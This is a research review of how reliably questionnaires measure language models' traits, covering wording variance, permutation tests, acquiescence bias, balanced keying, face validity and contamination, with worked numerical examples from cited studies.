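Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles several sources of error at once. Suppose a researcher gives a questionnaire to many models, in several wordings, with several runs of each. Every score is then a sum of five parts:

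score = overall average + model + wording + model-by-wording + run

The model part is how far a model's average over all wordings lies from the overall average. The wording part is how far a wording raises or lowers the average score across all models. The model-by-wording part is how much a wording's effect on one model differs from its average effect across models. The run part is whatever changes when the same model answers the same wording again.

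If the aim is to rank the models, the general effect of wording doesn't matter, because it moves them all equally. The reliability of an average over n_w wordings with n_r runs of each is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model-by-wording/n_w + V_run/(n_w × n_r)),

where each V is the variance of one part. Suppose the variances are 0.20 for model, 0.10 for model-by-wording and 0.05 for run. One run of one wording has a reliability of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.57.

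| Design | Queries per item for each model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 wording, 10 runs | 10 | 0.66 |
| 3 wordings, 1 run each | 3 | 0.80 |
| 10 wordings, 1 run each | 10 | 0.93 |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | 100 | 0.95 |

Running ten wordings once each is much more useful than running one wording ten times, though both take ten runs. Extra runs of one wording reduce only the run-to-run variance of 0.05, so even with unlimited runs its reliability can't exceed 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. Extra wordings reduce both sources of error, because each new wording also adds a run.

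A researcher who repeats only one wording won't notice the problem, because the model's reaction to that wording recurs in every run and looks like part of the true score. The correlation between two single runs would be (0.20 + 0.10)/0.35 = 0.86, which most psychologists would consider good, but the reliability across wordings is 0.57.

When comparing a model with a human norm, the average effect a wording has across all models also counts as error. If that effect has a variance of 0.05, the reliability of a single run falls from 0.57 to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. A wording that raises every model's extraversion score by half a point leaves their ranking unchanged, but could move all of them from below the human average to above it.

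Kishore found a similar pattern in simulated data for models that grade students' written requests. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed very well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94). The reliability of a single rating was 0.74 when the choice of prompt and model was counted as a source of error. Using five runs raised it to 0.78, while using four wordings raised it to 0.84.

Kishore chose the variances behind these figures for illustration, and real figures can be worse. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) found a reliability of only 0.348 when eight models ranked 15 outcomes through five methods of asking, although those methods differed far more than paraphrases do.

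Researchers should therefore add more wordings before adding more repeats, and give every model the same wordings. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, because three or four give a very uncertain estimate of the wording variance. Two experts should check before data collection that the paraphrases ask the same thing, since changes in meaning exaggerate the error. Near-copies of one sentence make the error look too small. Some repeats are still needed to separate the effect of a wording from random variation between runs.

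### A test for differences across wordings

Using several wordings makes the averages more reliable, but it can invalidate the usual statistical tests. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated market research. Ten models played shoppers of different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper read many paraphrases of a customer's message about wanting to buy sneakers or boots, and said whether the product interested them too.

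Helm and Priebe measured false alarms by splitting 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message into two groups and comparing them. Both groups describe the same product, so a test with a 5% threshold should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. They tried the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each message and treats every shopper as an independent coin toss. With 50 shoppers, it gave false alarms in 31% to 72% of comparisons for the nine models whose answers varied.

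The shoppers aren't independent, because they all read the same paraphrases. If the wording "I'm in the mood to buy trainers" raises the chance of a "yes", it tends to do so for many shoppers at once. Fifty shoppers who read the same five paraphrases therefore give plenty of evidence about how shoppers respond to those five sentences, but much less about whether they want to buy sneakers.

Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the wordings as the units of evidence:

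1. Pair each wording of message A with a wording of message B, and calculate the difference between their "yes" rates, averaged over all shoppers.
2. Average these differences over the pairs to get T.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if the labels A and B were interchangeable, and calculate the average again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as T.

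Suppose five pairs give differences of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and −0.02, so their average, T, is 0.052. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, and four of them give an average at least that far from zero. The p-value is therefore 4/32 = 0.125, which is weak evidence even if the survey had thousands of shoppers. With five pairs, the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32 = 0.0625, so reaching the 5% threshold requires at least six pairs.

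For the same 50 shoppers, this test reported a false difference in 2% to 8% of comparisons. This experiment is better evidence against the sign test than the accompanying proof. In the proof's equations, both messages have identical wording effects, which would cancel when one "yes" rate is subtracted from the other, but the effects of separate sets of paraphrases don't cancel in this way.

The experiment also confirms the advice to use a fixed number of queries for more wordings rather than more runs of each. When Helm and Priebe had the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model play 50 shoppers, with five wordings and 20 runs of each, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of samples. With 20 wordings and five runs of each, which takes the same number of queries, it detected the difference in every sample.

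The same reasoning applies when a researcher compares two models on one questionnaire. The researcher can calculate the difference between the models' scores under each wording and flip the signs of those differences. Hundreds of runs of a single wording would give only one such difference.

### From low to high consistency

The best-known early evidence of unreliable answers comes from Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They gave 17 models 693 questions from 39 questionnaires at temperature zero, as statements to answer with "yes" or "no". They tested whether a model gives the same answer to an item when its presentation changes, which is different from internal consistency, the agreement between different items.

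Some models stopped giving valid answers after trivial changes to the prompt. Adding one space after "Answer:" reduced the share of valid replies from Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 100% to zero. The team tested four other changes on the 15 models that usually gave valid answers: reversing the order of the options, replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", inserting a "not", and expressing the opposite meaning without a "not".

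All 15 models were more consistent than chance when the options were reversed, and most kept more than 70% of their answers. But when the wording was negated, ten of the 15 were close to or below the 50% consistency that random answers would achieve. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's open model Flan-T5-XL scored at least 0.6 on all four checks. On average, telling a model to play a particular kind of person made it less consistent under negation.

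The check without a "not" is a little unfair, because a person who can only answer yes or no can reasonably say "no" to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". This may partly explain why every model did worse on this check than on the one with an explicit "not". It can't explain the failures with "not", where a consistent respondent should reverse the answer.

These results describe old models, none of which had more than 13B parameters except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people kept the same answer across paraphrases of value-laden questions about 85% of the time. Of the nine recent models, eight always did, and Llama 4 Scout did about 90% of the time. The items may have been easy because the models strongly favored one answer, but these results are still very different from those of 2023.

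Some models still answer opposite statements inconsistently. Chidichimo and colleagues counted how often respondents answered two opposing personality items on the same side of the scale. People did this about 8% of the time and Scout about 21%, even though Scout gave the same answer to identical items 93% of the time.

### High correlations and unstable comparisons

Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave their eight models an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. They then paraphrased every item and gave each model the new version ten times. Across 32 averages, one for each model on each of four scales, the two versions correlated at 0.99 and differed by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

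This is strong evidence that the models' overall pattern of answers does not depend on the published wording, which they may have encountered in training. It is weaker evidence about the ranking of models, because the correlation pools four scales with different averages. Every model scored highest on "enticing", and that alone pushes the correlation up. An invented example with two models and two scales shows how far this can go:

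| | Enticing, original | Enticing, paraphrased | Alive, original | Alive, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The four original scores correlate with the four paraphrased scores at 0.99, but the two models swap order on both scales. The eight real models may well have kept their order. Correlating their original and paraphrased scores separately within each scale would show whether they did.

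The other study, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), found large changes despite high correlations. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave five models the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places respondents on economic and social axes, in English, Spanish and French. They made a second wording of each version by machine-translating it into German and back, and ran every version four times at temperature 0.5.

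For each model and language, the correlation between answers to the 62 items under the two wordings was between 0.79 and 0.97. GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlations, while the four newer models all had correlations of about 0.90 or above. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 units further to the economic right in Spanish than in English. With the new wording, the difference was −0.031. The new wording also moved the English economic scores of four models to the right, by between 0.906 and 2.469 units.

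Both findings can be true because a correlation ignores any shift that all the items share. If a model's answers to four items change from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 2, 2 and 3, the correlation between the two sets is 1, but the average rises by one point. The economic score adds the points from 18 items and divides by 8, so small changes in the same direction accumulate.

The difference between languages is even more fragile, because it depends on two scores that can change separately. It fell from 2.125 to −0.031, so the new wording must have moved GPT-3.5's English score 2.156 units further to the right than its Spanish score, an average of just under one scoring point per economic item.

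Random sampling is unlikely to account for all of this. The original difference had a standard deviation of 0.979 across runs, so the average of four runs has a standard error of about 0.49. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected responses to the two wordings in separate sessions, and translation through German may have altered the meaning of some statements, so the change isn't purely an effect of wording.

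Larger differences and broader claims were less affected by the change in wording. With the new wording, GPT-3.5 still scored 2.594 units further right economically in French than in English, down from 4.781. In English, all five models had started at least 4.87 units left of centre, so even after the largest of the four reported shifts, the model was still well to the left. A researcher could therefore use either wording to show that those four models lean left in English, but would need several wordings to say whether one leans further left than another.

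## Response bias: consistent answers that ignore the content

A model's answers can be consistent because it leans towards one end of the scale, regardless of the items' content. Suppose three models answer four statements about sociability, all worded so that agreement indicates extraversion. The first model answers 2 every time, the second 3 and the third 5. The items vary together perfectly, so Cronbach's alpha is 1, its highest possible value, even though the models would have given the same answers to statements about an unrelated topic.

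The best-known form of response bias is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. A sociable respondent agrees with "I am outgoing" and disagrees with "I am shy", while an acquiescent respondent agrees with both.

### Separating the trait from the bias

In their study of apparent psychological profiles, Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

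Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is the respondent's bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R is the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before anyone flips them, then

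F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2
b = (F + R)/2 − m

A model might have a forward mean of 4.0 and a reverse mean of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3. Its trait score is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias score is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is close to neutral on the trait, but it agrees with most statements.

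This model would score 4.0 on the forward-keyed items alone, but only 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on the reverse-keyed items alone, after reverse-scoring. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score of the same model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 2.4 |

The choice of items can therefore make the same model look outgoing or withdrawn. Meyer and colleagues compared profiles from forward-keyed items with profiles from reverse-keyed items and found a larger gap for every model than for the average person. Their index of bias was 0.09 for the average person and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for the models. The models' bias averaged 0.51 on questions about risk-taking and 0.30 on questions about personality.

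### Differences between models

The same two means show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in trait, those with a high forward mean have a low reverse mean. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together. When trait and bias are independent, with variances V_trait and V_bias, and noise is negligible, the correlation between F and R is

ρ = (V_bias − V_trait)/(V_bias + V_trait)

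Rearranging this gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

V_bias/(V_bias + V_trait) = (1 + ρ)/2

Bias accounts for none of the differences when the correlation is −1 and all of them when it is +1. Noise pulls the correlation towards zero and the bias share towards one half, but this hardly matters for scales with dozens of items.

Meyer and colleagues applied the formula to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with nearly balanced keying. They gave the questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, one item per conversation, and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. The correlations between the means of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items had opposite signs in models and people.

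| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| People | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. The correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. The bias tends to be weaker in larger and proprietary models, but it doesn't disappear.

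This is strong evidence against using ordinary questionnaire scores to rank models on a trait. If a scale has mostly forward-keyed items, the highest-scoring model may simply be the one that agrees most.

### Why consistency falls when the keying is balanced

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks: the five Big Five scales and 24 from a set of risk-taking measures that 1,507 people had completed. Some of these measures were choices between gambles, which can also be forward- or reverse-keyed. A model that favours the letter B looks like a risk-taker if the risky gamble is always option B, but not if the risky gamble is sometimes A and sometimes B.

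Among the models, scales with a larger share of reverse-keyed items appeared less consistent, with a correlation of −0.95. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation was close to zero, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. The relationship between reverse-keyed items and consistency was much weaker among people, at −0.41.

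Alpha falls because the positive and negative correlations between items nearly cancel in a balanced scale. In an invented example, the trait has a variance of 0.15 across models, the bias 0.85 and the noise in each item 0.60. Two forward-keyed items then have a covariance of 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.00 and a correlation of 1.00/1.60 = 0.63. After reverse-scoring, a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item have a covariance of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and a correlation of −0.44.

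| Ten-item scale | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with a second scale of the same design | Trait's share of the stable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forward-keyed | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15% |
| Half reverse-keyed | 0.26 | 0.71 | 100% |

The balanced scale has a much lower alpha but is the better measure of the trait. The bias raises scores on half the items and lowers them on the other half, so it cancels out in the total. The total would also be fairly repeatable on a new set of balanced items. Alpha is low despite this repeatability because its formula treats the disagreement between forward- and reverse-keyed items as random error.

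Meyer and colleagues conclude from low alphas that reliability vanishes once the keying is fully balanced. This conclusion is too strong, because low alphas show that the items don't agree with one another, but the balanced total may still be reliable. A better test would split each scale into two balanced halves and correlate the models' scores on them.

The finding that bias produces the apparent consistency is better supported. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, varying the order of the options, whether the model could see earlier items, and whether they read its written answer or its probabilities. The correlation between reverse keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

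Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", so a model that overlooked it would seem to agree with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. But removing the negated reverse-keyed items from the personality questionnaire changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by no more than 0.08.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports very high alphas, even though about half of its 240 direct items were reverse-keyed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern, because the study set each item's direction from the answers, according to whether the item rose or fell with the others on its scale. If a strong bias makes forward- and reverse-keyed items rise together, this method leaves both unflipped and alpha stays high. The high alphas are therefore evidence of a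 shared trait only if the directions found in the answers match the intended keying.

### Models can be alike and still have traits

A bias share of 81–90% describes how models differ from each other, not how strong a trait is in any one of them. Suppose every model in a group has an agreeableness of about 4.5 out of 5, with a variance of 0.01 across models, and the bias has a variance of 0.05. The bias share is then 0.05/0.06 = 83%, even though all the models are strongly agreeable and their biases are typically only about 0.2 points.

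This could easily happen, since developers train most models to be helpful, even-tempered assistants. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Their comparison of base and post-trained models suggested that post-training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. Both results fit the idea that models resemble one another, though the 3% figure doesn't separate traits from response bias.

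However, the models that Meyer and colleagues tested do not look strongly agreeable. Their estimated traits cluster near the midpoint on all five dimensions. This is evidence against a strong personality shared by all models, at least when each item appears in its own conversation.

The way items are presented may strongly affect response bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave GPT-4 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. It scored 3.25 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism with one item per prompt, and 4.20 and 2.02 with 20 items per prompt. Acquiescence can't fully explain the change, because the scores still moved in the desirable direction when every item was reverse-keyed, though only about half as far.

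Presenting items one at a time may therefore hide a profile that many models share. Alternatively, larger batches may create the profile by making it obvious that the questions come from a personality test. Given only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality questionnaire more than 90% of the time. It is unclear which way of presenting the items reveals a model's usual behaviour.

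There is also direct evidence that models differ in more than their biases. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and association with a gender. They split the ratings into parts, much as generalisability theory does:

rating = overall average + word + model + model-by-word + noise

The model part is a bias that raises or lowers all of a model's ratings. The model-by-word part is how a model's ratings of a particular word differ from the consensus after removing that bias. The model-by-word part made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. The consensus made up 32.1%, and bias and noise made up the rest.

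These differences formed a pattern specific to each model. A model's departures from the consensus on 13 of the rating scales predicted its departures on the remaining one better than other models' departures did. The results show that models can differ consistently in how they respond to content, although rating words is not the same as describing oneself, and Kriegmair and Wulff didn't test whether the patterns predict behaviour.

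In a study that Wulff also co-wrote, Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack dispositions. A high bias share could mean that the questionnaires are unsuitable, that the models have similar traits, or that they have no stable traits of this kind.

### Where the bias comes from

Meyer and colleagues argue that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, doesn't explain response bias. They say it would make models agree too much, whereas some of their models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom.

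They make a similar argument against social desirability as the explanation. A model that gives socially desirable answers should agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am rude". This moves forward- and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions, so the formula counts it as trait rather than bias. Random noise is also unlikely to be the explanation, since each model's bias had a fairly stable size and direction across similar scales.

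These are good reasons to reject a single tendency to agree in all models, but weaker reasons to rule out post-training as a cause, because each company trains its models differently and could make one too agreeable and another too reluctant. All 56 models were post-trained, so the study couldn't run the natural test of comparing them with their base versions.

An earlier and smaller study found only a tendency to agree. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to three models and compared their answers with those of about a million people. The models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". In the notation of Meyer and colleagues, the bias was about 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average for people was close to zero.

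By contrast, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concludes that models favour the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" These questions have correct answers, but models can still favour one word when answering them.

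The published counts don't support this conclusion. A model that answers by content says "no" to exactly one of the two questions, so its average "no" rate across the pair is 50%. In the English data, the average was between 35% and 40% for four models and 51% for GPT-4o, which suggests a lean towards "yes" if anything. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model had rejected the statement in a neutral version. This was the wrong comparison, because answering "no" to the "disagree" question means accepting the statement.

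*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also supports the idea that the direction of the bias depends on the model. It found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", including current reasoning models.

### Caution or a preference for "no"

A bias towards one answer word can look like a judgement about the world. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when open models answer that a tool is worth using. A typical question described a very dry room and asked whether using a humidifier would be wise. Each question had an evidence score from −3 to +3 for how much closer to normal the tool would bring the conditions described. The correct answer was "yes" whenever the score was above zero.

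Most models answered "yes" too rarely, which could reflect caution about acting or a bias toward the word "no". To distinguish between these explanations, Dong and colleagues gave 16 models three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant using the tool.

They estimated the evidence score at which each model would endorse using the tool half the time. A high threshold looks like caution. With c for the model's caution and b for its preference for "no", the thresholds are

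original wording: c + b
reversed wording: c − b

The average of the two thresholds gives the model's caution, c, and half their difference gives its preference for "no", b. For Qwen3.5-27B, the original threshold was +3.07 and the reversed threshold was −3.41. Its caution was −0.17, close to zero, and its preference for "no" was 3.24. For Microsoft's phi-4, the thresholds were +1.45 and +2.93, which gives a caution of 2.19 and a slight preference for "yes".

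Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "no" whether or not the question was reversed. They answered "yes" to 15–20% of the original questions and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones. Seven other models remained cautious under all three reversed wordings, and the remaining five gave mixed or unusable results. The direction of the Qwen models' preference is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because thresholds outside the range of the evidence scores are extrapolations.

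Phi-4 and Qwen3.5-27B both looked cautious when asked only whether using the tool was wise. Reversing the questions showed that phi-4 was responding to their content, while Qwen3.5-27B was mostly favoring a particular word. Response bias can therefore differ greatly between models, so researchers have to measure it in each one.

### The MMPI and its built-in checks

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) defend giving language models a human questionnaire. They used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), 567 true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. Each model answered as 100 fictional people with short biographies. Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to the value for human respondents.

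This is compatible with the results of Meyer and colleagues because their study compared models with one another, while Vasiliuk and colleagues compared characters played by the same model. If a model leans towards "true" by the same amount for every character, its bias adds nothing to the variance between characters, so alpha can be high however large the bias is. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) similarly found average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 for the Big Five when models played assigned characters.

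Vasiliuk and colleagues also changed the biographies. To raise a character's depression score, for example, they added a sentence saying the character had no illusions about success. In the large post-trained models they tested, strong descriptions of a trait moved the score in the expected direction at least 98% of the time. The answers therefore depended on content when the prompt supplied a personality, but this doesn't show what the scores mean when the prompt supplies none.

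Unlike most questionnaires, the MMPI includes scales for detecting careless or biased answers. The True Response Inconsistency scale uses pairs of opposite statements that a respondent has marked both true or both false. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale measures contradictory answers more generally. Vasiliuk and colleagues applied the usual cutoff for people, treating profiles that scored above 80 on the second scale as untrustworthy.

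The first scale flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96% of the time. On scales where the average across models and characters is 50, it scored 62 for cynicism, 64 for antisocial practices and 59 for depression. It scored only 36 for defensiveness, where nearly all the points come from answering "false". A researcher who ignored the validity check could have mistaken this response bias for unusual frankness and signs of a disorder.

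Checks like these can reject extreme cases, but they leave smaller biases in the scores that pass. A model with a moderate lean towards "true" could pass the check and still score higher on every scale that mostly counts "true" answers. Converting the scores to a scale centred on 50 also hides any lean that all the models share, because the conversion uses the models' own average as the norm.

### Balanced keying as a remedy

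The standard remedy is to use equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so that the bias cancels out of the total score. This method goes back to Lee Cronbach's work on response biases in the 1940s. The same principle applies to choices between labelled options. For example, a risky gamble should be labelled A as often as B.

If the questionnaire already exists, a researcher can average the forward- and reverse-keyed items separately and then give the two averages equal weight. The sexism questionnaire that Jung and colleagues used has 16 forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items. An ordinary average over all 22 leaves 10/22, or 45%, of the bias in the score, while equal weighting removes it. Equal weighting also makes the score noisier, because the six reverse-keyed items then count for as much as the other 16.

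Balanced keying can't recover a trait that the answers don't reflect. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a balanced score of 3, which looks like a moderate personality. Researchers should therefore report the bias alongside the trait. Here the bias is 1.0, and the identical answers show that the score of 3 doesn't measure the model's personality.

The method also assumes that the two kinds of item measure the same trait equally well. "I enjoy parties" and "I enjoy being alone" are not true opposites, and a respondent who agrees with both may be answering accurately. If every respondent found one set of items easier to agree with, the estimated biases would all shift by the same amount, but the correlation between F and R would not change. If respondents differed in how they understood the items, some real differences would look like bias. Balanced keying also does not remove social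 desirability, which affects the score in the same way as a trait.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half of the items, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly agree" and sometimes "strongly disagree". Nobody has yet tested this method, which would cancel a bias towards high numbers without requiring new statements. It wouldn't cancel a bias towards agreeing, since a model could still choose "agree" whichever number it was paired with. Comparing this method with ordinary reverse-keyed items could therefore show whether a model is biased towards high numbers or towards the word "agree".

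## Face validity: do the questions make sense when asked of a model?

A language model has never gone to a party or avoided a crowd. If it disagrees with "I like to go to parties" and agrees with "I avoid crowds", its answers match those of a consistent introvert, but they may have nothing to do with introversion. Balanced keying can't detect this problem, because the answers do respond to the content of the items.

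A questionnaire has face validity if it appears, to someone reading it, to measure its construct in the respondents who will answer it. Content validity is stricter, because the items must cover the whole construct and leave out unrelated matters. Researchers check this systematically, typically by asking a panel of experts to rate how relevant each item is to a written definition and to look for gaps. An item that five out of six experts consider relevant scores 5/6 = 0.83, and the developers rewrite or drop items that score too low. Ten items about parties would have high face validity as a measure of extraversion but poor content validity, because extraversion also includes assertiveness and energy.

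Psychometricians treat face validity as weak evidence because how an item looks doesn't show how people will answer it. "I try to be fair to people" looks like a good measure of agreeableness, but it is nearly useless if everyone agrees with it. Items that look irrelevant can still be useful. The original developers of the MMPI kept statements that patients answered differently from other people, even when they had no obvious connection with a disorder.

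Researchers can usually assume that a human respondent is able to answer the questions, but they can't assume this of a language model. Ye and colleagues add that researchers rarely check content validity, even for items they write specially for models.

### Parties, worries and offence

Taken literally, the item "I like to go to parties" is false of a language model or doesn't apply to it. A model that disagrees for this reason gets a lower extraversion score, however chatty it is. For example, suppose a ten-item extraversion scale has three items about parties and crowds. A model that answers 1 to these three items and 4 to the other seven scores (7 × 4 + 3 × 1)/10 = 3.1 instead of 4.0.

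Agreement is no easier to interpret, because it might come from a lively conversational style, response bias, or imitation of what a typical person would answer. A researcher could replace the item with "I keep conversations going with questions and jokes" and compare the model's answer with its transcripts.

The neuroticism item "I worry about things" could refer to felt anxiety, which nobody knows how to check in a model, or to a habit such as warning users about unlikely risks, which a researcher can measure by counting the warnings. The two readings can lead to opposite answers, since a model that often gives such warnings may have no anxiety.

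The time frame is also a problem, because worry goes on for days or months, while a model in a new conversation usually has no record of earlier ones. Researchers still give models clinical questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) includes symptom scales for anxiety and depression, partly to find out whether a chatbot's answers could harm users' mental health, which doesn't depend on whether the model itself is anxious.

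A model may also deny worrying because of its training. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, had 41 models answer items about distress as themselves and then as a typical person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The quarter of models least likely to describe themselves as distressed averaged 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a person. The quarter most likely to do so hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The low scorers could therefore give higher answers, but did not when describing themselves. A trained habit of denial would produce this pattern, but so would correctly distinguishing themselves from a person.

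"Women are too easily offended", from the sexism questionnaire that Jung and colleagues used, looks much easier to ask a model. It is a claim about women, so the respondent doesn't need a body or a social life. But the answer may not reveal the model's attitude. It would be an accurate report if the model judged women the same way elsewhere, for instance when advising a manager about a complaint. Agreement could instead reflect response bias or a prediction of what survey respondents say, and disagreement could mean only that the model has learned to reject such statements.

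Plisiecki and colleagues provide evidence that a very similar item, "Most women interpret innocent remarks or acts as being sexist", measures something in models other than what its wording suggests. The item belongs, along with "I am tense", to their scale of distress and other claims that assistants usually avoid. They chose original items for this scale partly because answers to them correlated with the rest of the scale across models. The item may therefore reflect a model's willingness to say things that developers discourage. It may also reflect response bias, because the underlying dimension correlated at 0.89 with acquiescence in the original data.

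### Ratings of five Big Five inventories

Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories before testing 244 models from 49 families. They found that the original human items did not have sufficient content validity, but that items adapted for language models could. They then gave the models the best-rated inventory.

Even that inventory did not reproduce the Big Five. Four of the five dimensions were so strongly correlated (at least 0.92) that they effectively formed one. At 0.92, two scores share about 85% of their variance, so the second adds little information. Experts can judge whether an item on careful planning describes something a model does, but they can't tell from its wording whether models will answer it much as they answer an item on kindness.

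Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, could explain the collapse. If some models describe themselves more flatteringly than others, those models will score higher on several admirable traits at once. The shift towards desirable scores after post-training fits this explanation. Response bias could have a similar effect if agreeing with most of the items raised the score, and we can't tell from the correlations alone which was responsible.

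### The cost of an obvious item

An item with high face validity also makes it easy to see which answer looks good. Models have a further advantage over most people because the questionnaire and its scoring instructions may have been in their training data, a problem called contamination.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four published questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

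| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing keyword of an item | 41% correct | 79% correct |
| Name the dimension an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Give the official points for each answer (average error) | 0.33 points | 0.02 points |
| Answer so as to get a requested score (average error) | 0.44 points | 0.11 points |

Han and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are strongly contaminated. Their best evidence is that models could fill in keywords missing from the items, although a comparison with unpublished items would show how many a model could guess. The models' ability to name the dimension an item measures is much weaker evidence, because a student who had never seen "I am talkative" would also assign it to extraversion. The item has high face validity. The models were poor at reciting whole items, partly because some refused for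 copyright reasons.

A model could produce a chosen profile by either remembering the scoring or working it out, and the difference hardly matters for interpreting a score. But the researchers in this experiment asked for particular scores, so the results show what models can do when instructed, not what they do by default.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence about models' default behaviour. Salecha and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's scores became more desirable when it received more items per prompt, also tried telling the model that it was completing a Big Five survey. With one item per prompt, this moved its answers in the desirable direction about as far as giving it five items at a time without telling it. The batch size stayed the same, so identifying the test can itself change the answers. The effect was about as large when the items were paraphrased, so it doesn't depend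 on memory of their exact wording.

How often a model recognised the test did not fully predict how much its scores changed. GPT-3.5 identified the test from five items only 45% of the time, less than half as often as Claude 3. But when the batch size rose from one to ten, GPT-3.5's scores moved by 0.48 human standard deviations, compared with 0.29 and 0.62 for the two Claude 3 models.

Psychologists traditionally detect flattering self-descriptions by asking people whether they agree with statements that describe admirable behaviour but are seldom entirely true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the example "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who agrees with many such statements is probably exaggerating. But an assistant that apologises every time a user corrects it might be right to agree, so this check has its own face validity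 problem.

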